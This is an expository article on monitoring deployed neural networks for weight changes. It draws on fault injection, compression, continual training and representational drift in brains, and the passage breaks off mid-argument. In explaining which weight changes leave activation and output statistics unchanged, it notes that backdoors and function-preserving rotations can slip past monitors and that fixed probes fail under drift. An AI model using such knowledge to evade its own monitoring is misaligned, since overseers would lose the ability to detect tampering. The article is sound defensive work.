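# Detecting Weight Changes in Deployed Neural Networks from Activation and Output Statistics

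## What can change in a deployed network and what a monitor sees

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers set during training. These weights can change after deployment, by design or by accident, while the network's answers still look normal. People may miss such a change because they tend to treat a deployed network as fixed and already tested. To look for changes without reading the weights, a monitor can track summary statistics of the network's activations and outputs and raise an alarm when they depart from their earlier values.

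A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (Schürholt and Borth, 2020) points out that developers often train deployed models further and cannot feasibly repeat rigorous testing after every step, so they need a signal for when to test again. Overall accuracy is a poor signal because it may not change when a model picks up a bias about one class of inputs. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes language models that absorb new material by adding a learned correction to a fixed set of low-precision weights. The shipped file stays identical, yet in the worst case the corrected model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 28.67 to 71.0 on text from other domains.

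### A small network at work

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for the network's current input. A common choice of function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero.

Take a toy network with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, two units in a middle ("hidden") layer, and two possible outputs, A and B. The hidden units compute

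h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and the last layer turns them into one score per output, called a logit:

z_A = h₁ + h₂ and z_B = 0.5h₁ + 2h₂.

For the input (2, 1) the activations are 2.5 and 1, and the logits are 3.5 and 3.25. A function called the softmax converts logits to probabilities,

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which gives A a probability of 0.56 and B 0.44. The logarithms of these, −0.58 and −0.83, are the log probabilities, or logprobs. A language model works the same way with billions of weights and one logit for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. It then draws the next token at random from the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so that a low temperature concentrates nearly all the probability on the top token.

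If the weight from x₁ to h₂ changes from 1 to 1.5, the activation of h₂ on the input (2, 1) doubles to 2. The logits become 4.5 and 5.25, and the probability of A drops to 0.32, so the network now predicts B. On the input (1, 2), the sum inside h₂ changes from −1 to −0.5, but the ReLU maps both values to zero, so nothing downstream changes.

Activation statistics summarise such numbers over many inputs. Across these two inputs, the mean activation of h₂ rises from 0.5 to 1 and its maximum from 1 to 2, but its share of zeros stays at one half. An engineer who logged only the share of zeros would therefore miss the change, even though it reversed an answer. If the traffic consisted only of inputs like (1, 2), no statistic would reveal it.

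Real monitors record much the same quantities. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built a hardware monitor for a small image classifier that records eight numbers from each inference (one run of the network on one input). Two are the mean and standard deviation of the input. Three come from inside the network and are the mean activation and share of zeros in the first layer and the maximum activation in a later one. The last three are the output's top probability, its margin over the runner-up, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

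### How weights come to differ

The most ordinary cause of a weight change is an announced update. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four dates between June and November 2026 on which the company moved the name "chat-latest" to a newer model, so programs using that name got different weights without any change to their own code. Many providers also offer names tied to one version, and customers expect the weights behind these names to stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) observed in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that customers have no practical way to verify this. (An API is the interface through which a customer's program sends requests to a provider's model.) A provider might silently alter a model to block a newly discovered way around its safety training, or replace it with a compressed copy to save money. This kind of compression, called quantization, stores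 every weight with fewer bits, which changes most of them slightly.

Fine-tuning also makes small, sometimes tiny, changes across the network. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between a model's weights before and after a single training step on one example. For a language model with half a billion weights, the distance was 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and confines the update to a few directions.

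A memory fault, by contrast, changes one weight, perhaps enormously. Computers usually store a weight as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a weight of 0.5 by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Meta (2024) uses the term "parameter corruption" for hardware faults that alter a model's stored weights. It is harder to say how often this happens. Meta (2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, against an older figure of one per million for random bit flips, but the newer figure also covers chips that miscalculate, which can happen without changing any stored weight. Corruption also doesn't always resemble a flipped bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study that injected faults into a simulated graphics processor, found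 that some results became zero, infinite or "not a number", and that most of the bit flips affected more than one bit.

An attacker can cause similar damage by repeatedly accessing one region of memory, which can disturb the bits stored next to it. Someone inside the company or its supply chain could instead install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. Backdoors are hard for any statistical monitor to detect because they are designed to leave the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged.

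Some systems keep learning after deployment, though they are still the exception. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems trained by reward should keep adapting after deployment, but concede that they typically stop. Cursor, which makes a code editor, called it unusual when it began releasing new versions of its code-completion model throughout the day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar cycle for Cursor's coding model, Composer, which collects users' reactions, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of evaluations and deploys the result, as often as every five hours. Operators of such systems already know that the weights have changed, so an alarm reporting only that would be useless. They want to know whether the weights changed in a way that nobody intended.

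### Four events that look alike

Someone who says "the model has changed" may mean that its weights differ, that its internal features differ, that the same input now gets a different output, or that the inputs are different. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in a layer's activations, responds to. These four things change separately more often than one might expect.

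Weights can change with no effect on behaviour. In the toy network, doubling both weights into h₁ and halving both weights out of it doubles h₁'s activation but leaves every output the same. Behaviour can also change while the hidden layer stays the same, for example if the fault is in the last layer's weights, and a monitor attached to the hidden units cannot detect the change. Features can shift gradually while performance stays steady, which is called representational drift. The inputs can also change on their own. An ageing camera, or a service that gains customers in a new country, will shift average activations even though the weights are unchanged.

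A commercial service can also behave differently when the network's weights have not changed, because the customer uses a product built around the network. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints from the spring of 2026 about its coding assistant to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to be brief. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) states that the underlying weights were not affected. The bug and the added instruction changed the input the network received, even when the user typed the same words as before. Infrastructure faults can also change a service's behaviour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributed intermittent poor responses to three infrastructure bugs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection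 in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that these bugs affected 16% of the requests to one model at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

If the input, the weights and the arithmetic are all the same, every activation must be the same. Many monitors therefore run a fixed set of reference inputs. If the activations on these inputs change, the traffic cannot be the cause, and the likely causes are changes in the weights or in the software and hardware around them.

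### Detection as a statistical test

A monitor compares later values of a chosen statistic with a baseline, recorded during a period when the monitor's operator trusts the weights. Later values do not match the baseline exactly, even on one fixed input. In a 2025 study of logprobs, Chauvin and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the logprob of each candidate token varied around its average. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different processors. A check for exact equality would therefore raise an alarm on an unchanged model.

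So the comparison has to be statistical. The null hypothesis is that the weights at the time of the check, θ₁, equal the baseline weights, θ₀, and the test raises an alarm when it rejects this hypothesis. The false-positive rate is the share of checks on an unchanged model that raise an alarm. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when the model has changed. The owner picks a threshold for the statistic, and a stricter threshold lowers both the false-positive rate and the power.

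A permutation test can set a threshold without assuming much about the noise. The monitor collects measurements from before and after a possible change and computes the distance between the two averages. It then pools the measurements, splits the pool at random many times, and computes the same distance for each split. If the original distance exceeds 99% of those from the random splits, the difference is significant at the 1% level. A significant difference in outputs doesn't prove that the weights changed, because a software upgrade can also alter outputs. The test also can't detect weight changes that preserve the network's function, since they leave the outputs the same.

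The AUC summarises a detector over all thresholds as the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. A detector with a respectable AUC can still miss most changes at a low false-positive rate. Suppose a statistic is normally distributed and a weight change shifts its mean by one standard deviation. The AUC is then 0.76, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the threshold sits 2.33 standard deviations above the baseline mean, and a single check catches the change only 9% of the time. Loosening the threshold is not much of a remedy, because even at 1% an hourly check of a healthy model gives about 88 false alarms a year.

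Repeated measurement helps much more. Averaging 25 independent measurements cuts the noise fivefold, so the same shift equals five standard errors and power at the 1% level rises above 99%. A corrupted weight stays corrupted until someone reloads the model, so every later inference is another chance to detect it, whereas a single malicious or unusual input offers only one. Sateesan and Dushku base their design on this difference between persistent and transient anomalies.

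Their monitor learns a normal range for each of its eight numbers and flags any inference in which at least one number falls outside its range. They allow an overall false-positive rate of 1%, split evenly across the eight numbers and the two ends of each range, so each end cuts off 0.0625% of normal values. A single flag does not set off an alarm, which takes two or more flags within three successive inferences. Suppose that flags occur independently, each with probability p. The chance of an alarm in a window of three is then 3p²(1 − p) + p³. This is about 0.0003 for a healthy model, with a measured p of 0.0103. For a damaged model with two in three inferences flagged, it is 0.74, and later windows soon give more chances to raise an alarm.

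It is doubtful that successive flags are independent in practice. A camera pointed at one unusual scene will produce several in a row, and Sateesan and Dushku want tests on ordered, uncorrupted sequences before anyone chooses a rule. Persistent flags don't identify the cause either, because a worn sensor and a corrupted weight can both produce them. Repeated checks also cannot detect a change that leaves the statistic unaltered.

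### Three levels of access

What a monitor can observe depends on who runs it. The operator can read the weights and every activation. Meta (2025) describes an operator's monitor, called divergence detection, that records each neuron's (unit's) usual output distribution and checks for departures from it while the model serves requests. Meta calls the method costly and applies it to a sample of the traffic.

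Some customers receive logprobs along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues queried endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, where each endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request, but only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A new release can also remove this access. According to OpenAI's September 2026 notes for GPT-6 Astra, the model supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature.

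Customers who get only text can still estimate a token's probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the token appears, but this takes many requests. The standard error after n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about five percentage points for a hundred answers when p is near one half. In the toy network, a hundred answers before the change and a hundred after would probably reveal the fall from 0.56 to 0.32. A fall of one percentage point would need around 20,000 answers before and 20,000 after to reach two standard errors. Logprobs would show it in a handful of requests if they were steady enough.

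At every level, the detection problem is to determine which weight changes move which statistics by more than their normal variation. Let s be a statistic that the observer can compute, and let σ be its standard deviation over repeated checks of the unchanged model. A change from θ₀ to θ₁ is detectable through s if it moves the expected value of s by several times σ.

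## Weight changes that leave behaviour the same

A change in a network's weights from θ₀ to θ₁ is function-preserving if f(x; θ₀) = f(x; θ₁) for every possible input x, where f(x; θ) is the network's output on x with weights θ. The rescaling of h₁ in the toy network was one example. Such changes are easy to construct in almost any network, and their effect on the activation statistics ranges from slight to large.

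### Swapping, rescaling and mixing units

Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose output is

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x).$$

Each hidden unit has one row of incoming weights in the matrix W₁ and one column of outgoing weights in the readout W₂. The function σ, such as the ReLU, acts on each unit separately.

Exchanging two rows of W₁ and the same two columns of W₂ swaps two units. The readout then adds the same products in a different order, so the output stays the same whatever σ is. A layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 such orderings, all of which compute the same function.

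The toy network's rescaling multiplied the unit's incoming weights by 2 and its outgoing weights by ½. Any positive α and 1/α would also leave the output unchanged, because the ReLU satisfies max(0, αz) = α max(0, z). α can vary continuously, so the change to the weights can be tiny (α = 1.0001) or large (α = 1,000). *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses two further changes that add units. One inserts a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, so its incoming weights can be anything. The other duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies.

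A linear network, which has no σ, allows far more weight changes that preserve the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁. Each hidden unit may then compute a linear combination of what several units computed before. In a ReLU network this usually fails, because combining the sums before the ReLU differs from combining the activations after it. The two give the same result for every input to the ReLU only if Q reorders the hidden units, rescales them by positive factors, or does both.

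### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. It has hidden weights [[1, 0], [0, 3]], a ReLU, and readout weights [2, 1]. The input (1, 0) produces activations of 1 and 0 and an output of 2. The input (0, 1) produces activations of 0 and 3 and an output of 3. The two units therefore have mean activations of 0.5 and 1.5, and the layer's mean activation is 1.0. The table compares this network with three variants that compute the same function.

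| Version | Hidden weights | Readout | Unit means | Layer mean | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [[1, 0], [0, 3]] | [2, 1] | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.0 | 2, 3 |
| Units swapped | [[0, 3], [1, 0]] | [1, 2] | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 2, 3 |
| Unit 1 doubled | [[2, 0], [0, 3]] | [1, 1] | 1.0, 1.5 | 1.25 | 2, 3 |
| Unit 1 doubled, unit 2 cut by a third | [[2, 0], [0, 2]] | [1, 1.5] | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 2, 3 |

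An engineer who tracks the layer mean would miss the swap. They would also miss the last variant, although it changes all four non-zero weights. Doubling unit 1 alone would raise the layer mean by 25% and probably set off an alarm, even though every answer would stay the same. The engineer therefore cannot use a steady mean to rule out a weight change, or a shift in the mean to conclude that behaviour has changed.

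Recording each unit's mean separately would catch all three variants, but it would also raise more alarms about harmless changes. The share of zeros would catch none of them. It is one half for each unit in every row of the table, because multiplying by a positive number never changes whether a value is zero. A monitor could also multiply each unit's mean by its outgoing weight to get the unit's average contribution to the output. These contributions are 1 and 1.5 in all four versions, apart from their order, but computing them requires access to the readout weights.

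The same network shows why the ReLU rules out general blends. A quarter turn, Q = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], changes the hidden weights to [[0, −3], [1, 0]] and the readout to [−1, 2]. The outputs would still be 2 and 3 without the ReLU, but the second input now produces a sum of −3 in unit 1, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the output for that input falls from 3 to 0.

### Rotations inside a language model

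The non-linear functions in a language model rule out such blends within a block too. But a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, also carries a list of activations, called the residual stream, from block to block. Each block reads from the stream and adds its result to it. No non-linear function acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time, so the whole stream can be rotated.

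Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which QᵀQ is the identity. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument for a block that computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x). Replace W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out, and feed the block Qx instead of x. It now computes

$$Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}Qx) = Q\,F(x).$$

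The input weights cancel the rotation before σ is applied, and the output weights restore it. Adding the result to the stream gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), which is the original stream rotated by Q, so the next block can handle it the same way. The last layer undoes the rotation when it computes the logits.

Two parts of a transformer, normalisation and attention, need extra care. Most models normalise the stream before each block. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the activations by their overall size, which a rotation doesn't change, but the learned scale factors that follow must first be merged into neighbouring weights. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends on the choice of axes. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning* notes that a LayerNorm model must be rewritten in an equivalent RMSNorm form before it can be rotated. Attention compares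 tokens by multiplying lists of numbers called queries and keys. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that applying the same rotation to both lists leaves their products, and so the attention pattern, unchanged. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that such transformations leave a whole model's output unchanged on any input sequence. It remarks that they can generally go undetected, though one of its own tests, which inspects the models' internals, is robust to them.

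People rotate models in practice. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models to remove outlier activations, so that the models can run on four-bit numbers. The rotation preserves the model's outputs up to rounding error, but the compression to four bits changes them.

Whether a monitor detects the rotation depends on where it measures activations. If μ is the vector of mean activations in the stream, the rotation turns it into Qμ, which has the same length but can have different coordinates. A monitor that tracks these coordinates can therefore detect the rotation. Inside the block, just after σ, every activation is exactly the same as before, so a monitor there would detect no change.

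### The solution manifold

Braun and colleagues worked out how much freedom a two-layer linear network has once it fits its training data as well as possible. The set of all weights that achieve this is the solution manifold, a smooth surface in the space of possible weights. Membership asks for less than function preservation, since it constrains the outputs on the training inputs only. Every solution has hidden weights of the form

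$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top} + \Gamma_1 P_i + \Gamma_2 P_u.$$

The training data determine S and V, which describe the best linear fit. The first term carries the information the task needs, and Q, a nearly arbitrary matrix, sets how this information is distributed across the units. P_i selects directions in which the training inputs vary but which don't matter for the answer. The weights Γ₁ on these directions are free as long as the readout can cancel their influence. P_u selects directions in which the training inputs have no component, so the weights Γ₂ on them are completely free.

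This last term matters most for detection. Suppose the two-unit network has a third input, x₃, that is zero in all its traffic. If the weight from x₃ to unit 1 changes from 0 to 5, every activation and output on that traffic stays the same, so no statistic computed from them can reveal the change. On the input (1, 0, 1), however, the activation of unit 1 rises from 1 to 6 and the output from 2 to 12. Reference inputs help only if they have a component along the directions in which the weights differ, and a fixed set drawn from ordinary traffic may well miss the same directions as the traffic.

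Braun and colleagues took a random walk along the manifold. The weights and hidden activations changed continuously, while the outputs on the training data stayed the same. At the start of the walk, they also fitted a linear decoder, a simple formula that reads the correct answer off the hidden activations. They then held its coefficients fixed, and its error soon grew. The network's own readout stayed as accurate as before because it changed along with the hidden layer. A safety monitor that uses a fixed formula to read some property from a model's activations could fail in the same way, and its errors would then indicate nothing about the model's answers.

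Robustness to noise in the weights narrows this freedom. If small random errors disturb all the weights, the expected training error is, with suitably scaled noise,

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c\right),$$

where P is the number of training examples, X contains all their inputs, c is a constant and the double bars denote a sum of squares. An error in an outgoing weight does more damage when the activation it multiplies is large, and an error in an incoming weight does more damage when the outgoing weight is large. In a linear version of the two-unit network, the two sums of squares total 15. In the table's last variant they come to 11.25, and no choice of rescaling gets them below 10. Noise therefore favours some scales over others where the outputs alone are indifferent.

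Braun and colleagues prove that all the solutions most robust to such noise have the same similarities between inputs, measured by the dot product of their hidden activations. These solutions can still differ by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, and in their weights on unseen directions. Even among them, a single unit's average activation can therefore change without changing behaviour, whereas the pairwise similarities on the training inputs are fixed. A network can be robust to noisy inputs, or perform well on new data, without being one of these solutions.

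The theory covers only linear networks, but experiments suggest the same is true of ReLU networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its activations on 1,024 training images so that a plot of them resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. In a second experiment, they modified eight trained networks in four ways: rescaling, adding idle units, duplicating units, and changing weights on unseen input directions. None of these changes raised the test error when noise was close to zero. Input noise harmed only the networks with changed weights on unseen directions. Weight noise harmed the other three kinds, but it harmed networks with duplicated units least because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out. Adding noise can therefore distinguish networks that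 perform alike on clean data, but the type of noise needed depends on how their weights differ.

### How continued training produces drift

Nothing so far explains why a network would move along its solution manifold. Noisy training is one reason. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, each update uses only one or a few examples and changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,g(x;\theta),$$

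where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, the direction in which the error on example x rises fastest. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, studied a linear network that learns to reproduce its input and carries on training after it has succeeded.

The gradient averaged over all examples is zero on the manifold, but the gradient for a single example usually is not. Each update therefore moves the weights slightly off the manifold. The average error is higher there, so later updates pull the weights back, and their distance from the manifold fluctuates within limits. Nothing pulls them back along the manifold, where the average error is constant, so small steps in that direction accumulate into a random walk. The walk is slow compared with the fluctuations because these steps occur only when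 the weights are already slightly off the manifold.

With n inputs and p hidden units, the network has 2np weights, and the manifold along which they drift has np − n(n + 1)/2 dimensions. For ten inputs and a hundred hidden units, that is 945 dimensions out of 2,000. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov included a penalty on large weights, which restricts the drift to rotations. The hidden activation patterns for all inputs rotate rigidly together, while their lengths only fluctuate. A monitor would therefore detect steady change in individual units but little change in overall activation strength. Activation patterns drift more slowly for inputs that occur more often.

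Data irrelevant to the task can also cause drift. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) studies networks that have learned to ignore part of their input. Their drift becomes faster as the irrelevant part grows in variance or in number of dimensions. In one of the networks, an example pushes the weights away from the solution only if it mixes relevant and irrelevant components. The rate of drift per update in that network is proportional to the cube of the learning rate η, so halving η makes drift eight times slower. Someone who knew only the accuracy and the relevant inputs could not predict how fast the activations were moving.

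Drift can also have a direction. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, illustrate this with two weights, a and b, and an error of (ab)². The error is zero whenever b = 0, whatever the value of a. If noise moves the weights to a = 10 and b = 0.1, the gradient is 20 for b and 0.2 for a, so gradient descent pushes b back towards zero and also reduces a slightly. With repeated noise, a shrinks, and the weights settle where the error rises less steeply around them.

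In a ReLU network, this slow push can switch units off. Ratzon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it walked along a corridor. They added noise to the updates and kept training long after the error had levelled off. The share of units that responded to at least one input slowly fell, and the remaining units responded to more specific positions. Noise tends to silence units because a unit that never responds is insensitive to small errors in its weights. The result held across several tasks and learning rules in more than a thousand simulations, although noise in the training targets silenced fewer units and instead made their activity sparser. With ordinary gradient descent and no noise, nothing changed after the error had converged.

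Ratzon and colleagues divide learning into three overlapping phases. In the first, performance improves. In the second, performance is steady while the activity statistics and the units' preferences both change. In the third, the statistics also settle, and only the preferences keep changing. An engineer who monitored the share of active units would get alarms throughout the second phase, even though performance had not dropped. The alarms would stop in the third phase, while the weights were still changing.

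### Drift in brains

Neuroscientists discovered representational drift by recording the same cells for weeks. Rule, Loback and colleagues (*Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, 2020) analysed recordings from the posterior parietal cortex of mice running a familiar virtual maze. Of the cells strongly tuned to a location, 60% had changed their tuning after two weeks and 80% over 30 days, while the animals' performance stayed stable.

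On any one day, a weighted sum of the cells' activity gave the mouse's position to within about 47 centimetres on average, compared with roughly 1.5 metres by chance. Weights fitted on one day were less accurate on other days, and the error grew with the time between them. Newly fitted weights could recover the position, so the information was still there. Changing the weights by about 10% a day was enough to keep up with the drift. Purely random drift of the same size would have required changes of about 93% a day, so the drift in these mice was far from random.

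In the mouse data, some of the drift affected the directions of activity that carried information about the task, more than chance would produce, so the drift was not purely movement along a manifold. Rule and colleagues conclude that no fixed readout could keep working indefinitely and that the rest of the brain must adjust. *Stability through plasticity* models an idealised case in which weights drift randomly in directions that the readout ignores, and performance is perfect by construction.

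How fast cells drift depends on the brain region. In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) measured the line angle that each cell responded to best and found a median drift of only about 0.3° a day. When the mice wore goggles that let them see lines at a single angle, the cells' preferences moved towards that angle, but the drift became no larger. In the researchers' model of these results, random turnover of synapses, the connections between neurons, causes the drift and normal visual experience limits it. The recordings cannot confirm this because they show activity, not synapses. Activity patterns can also shift while connections stay fixed, as happens among the recurrent units of the model in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (Godin and Thivierge, 2026).

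Data from the hippocampus suggest that average firing rates sometimes change while individual cells drift, which complicates the comparison. *Excitatory and inhibitory hippocampal neurons differ in their homeostatic adaptation* summarises evidence that circuits return to a set firing rate after a disturbance by adjusting their synapses and their ion channels, the pores that control a cell's electrical activity. This evidence does not show that averages stay constant during drift. Ratzon and colleagues examined four sets of recordings from rats and mice in surroundings that were new or fairly new to them. In three, the share of cells tuned to a place fell over time, and in the fourth the number of active cells fell. In a fifth set, from mice with six to nine days' prior experience, the share of tuned cells stayed steady. They suggest that these mice had already reached the third phase. This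 is plausible, but one of the four declining sets came from mice that already had three to five days' experience, and the experiments differed in other ways.

An average can stay steady after a change that appears only under stress. Alonso, Rue and Marder (2023), in *Gating of homeostatic regulation of intrinsic excitability produces cryptic long-term storage*, simulated a neuron that adjusts its ion channels until its activity, as measured by three calcium sensors, is close to a target. They injected the same electric current three times and let the cell recover in between. The first injection turned its regular bursts of spikes into continuous firing, the second produced irregular bursts, and during the third the cell burst regularly from the start. After each recovery, the cell had nearly its old rhythm and a slightly different waveform, but the amounts of each channel had changed, and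 the difference became obvious only at the next injection. A later model by Mondal, Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Persistent adaptation through dual-timescale regulation of ion channel properties*, also recovers faster from a repeated challenge while its baseline activity appears unchanged. Both results come from simulations, though experiments on real neurons prompted them.

The sensors in these models also monitor the cell, and they can miss large changes in it. Alonso and colleagues describe earlier work which found that three quite different firing patterns can have the same average calcium level, which is why later models use three sensors instead of one. Three sensors were still too few in one run of the older model. After 50 minutes their readings were almost on target, but the cell had stopped bursting and some of its channel densities had grown by seven orders of magnitude.

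### Where the comparison with deployed networks fails

Most deployed networks are frozen, so there is no training noise that could move their weights along the manifold of weights that produce the same behaviour. If a frozen network's activations on fixed reference inputs change by more than the usual numerical noise, its operator should not attribute the change to the kind of gradual drift that is normal in mouse brains.

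Faults and tampering also do not tend to stay on the manifold of weights that compute the same function. A ReLU network with 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden units and 10 outputs has about 813,000 weights, not counting biases, but only 1,024 independent ways to rescale its units. A random change to all its weights will almost certainly change the function, though the effects of a small change may be too slight to notice. A change confined to an idle unit or to an input that is always zero would not affect the outputs on the traffic the network receives. Most changes that exactly preserve a frozen network's function are deliberate, such as when engineers rotate a model before compressing it.

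The mouse's brain can adjust its readout, and the simulated neuron restores its rhythm by rebuilding its channels, but a frozen network also cannot repair itself. When a memory fault corrupts a weight in one layer of a deployed model, the other layers do not adjust to compensate, so the error can spread to the output. This should make many faults easier to detect than drift, because nothing restores the averages.

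The evidence on drift applies more directly to systems that keep learning, such as Cursor's Composer. In these systems, a slow fall in the share of active units might be a harmless product of noisy training, but it might equally reflect a change in behaviour. The training is meant to change how the model behaves, so an operator cannot assume the steady performance that defines representational drift.

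## When an average hides a change

A weight change can reverse a network's answers and leave every average unchanged. The two-unit network from the previous section can illustrate this. It has hidden weights [[1, 0], [0, 3]] and readout weights [2, 1], and it again receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often.

### Two answers exchanged

If we replace the hidden weights with [[0, 1], [3, 0]] and keep the readout, each unit responds to the input that the other unit used to respond to.

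| Version | Activations on (1, 0) | Activations on (0, 1) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Changed | 0, 3 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Both answers are now wrong, but the units still have means of 0.5 and 1.5, variances of 0.25 and 2.25, maxima of 1 and 3, and zeros half of the time. The correlation between them is still −1, because the layer produces the same two activation patterns as before, each on half of the inputs. No statistic of the activations can reveal the change unless it accounts for which input produced which pattern. The distribution of outputs doesn't reveal it either, since half of them are still 2 and half are still 3. An engineer has to run (1, 0) again and compare the answer with the old one.

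The averages hide this change only because the two inputs are equally frequent. If (1, 0) made up 60% of the traffic, the change would move the unit means from 0.6 and 1.2 to 0.4 and 1.8, and the mean output from 2.4 to 2.6. A change that is hidden in weekday traffic may therefore show up in the averages at the weekend, when the mix of inputs can differ.

### Equal scores from different answers

Changes cancel exactly in an average only by coincidence, but they often cancel in part. The best evidence comes from compressed language models, because researchers have compared their answers with the originals' one question at a time. A benchmark score averages ones for correct answers and zeros for wrong ones, so an answer that becomes wrong offsets one that becomes right. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called these reversals "flips" and found that compressed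 models can have many of them while their accuracy stays close to the original's.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models from public records of individual answers. A median of 12% of questions flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while accuracy changed by a median of only 2.2 percentage points. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, yet in half of those more than 7% of the questions flipped. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right. Singh cautions that equal counts are more likely to arise by chance on such a short test, and that the records are not a random sample of compressed models because they contain only what people chose to publish.

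Comparing the models question by question also reduces the noise in the accuracy difference. If two equally accurate models disagree on a share p of N questions, the difference between their measured accuracies has variance p/N. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives 2γ(1 − γ)/N instead, where γ is the accuracy. This is five times too large when γ is 50% and p is 10%. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B whose accuracy had dropped by 0.79 points. The drop looked like noise when they treated the runs as independent, but the question-by-question comparison gave a p-value of 0.000017.

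Their test, a version of McNemar's 1947 test, counts only the questions on which the models disagree and checks whether the new model gets more of them wrong than right. Because it detects only a decline in accuracy, it would miss the change in Singh's extreme case, where a third of the questions had flipped. An engineer who wants to detect any change should count all the flips. Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur after software optimisations that in theory change nothing, because rounding errors alter some answers. The count therefore needs a baseline from the unchanged model. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision model can be compressed before its decisions change, obtains one by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and data orderings.

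None of this works on ordinary traffic, which rarely repeats and comes without an old answer to compare. It requires reference inputs.

### Directions that leave every average unchanged

Effects can also cancel across weights. Suppose a monitor tracks k averages of a network with q weights. A small change δ in the weights shifts the averages by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx M\delta,$$

where M is a matrix with k rows and q columns, and each entry is the rate at which one average changes with one weight. Requiring Mδ = 0 imposes k conditions on q unknowns. At least q − k independent directions of change therefore leave all the averages where they were, to first order.

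Suppose we monitor only the mean output of the original two-unit network, which is 2.5. Changing only the two non-zero hidden weights, by δ₁ and δ₂, shifts this mean by δ₁ + 0.5δ₂. Raising the first weight by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.2 therefore leaves the mean at 2.5, even though the two outputs change to 2.2 and 2.8.

Averages can miss far more kinds of weight change in a large network. Sateesan and Dushku's monitor uses eight numbers, two that describe the input and six that depend on the weights. If an engineer averaged those six over the traffic of a network with 600,000 weights, the weights could change in at least 599,994 independent directions without moving any of the averages. Sateesan and Dushku also tried a detector with up to 232 numbers per inference, and averaging those would still leave at least 599,768 such directions.

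The count sounds worse than it is, at least for accidents. The directions exist, but a random change almost never lies exactly in them. Let m be the row of M that belongs to one average. A random change of length ρ, with no preferred direction, typically shifts that average by about

$$\frac{\rho\,\lVert m\rVert}{\sqrt{q}}.$$

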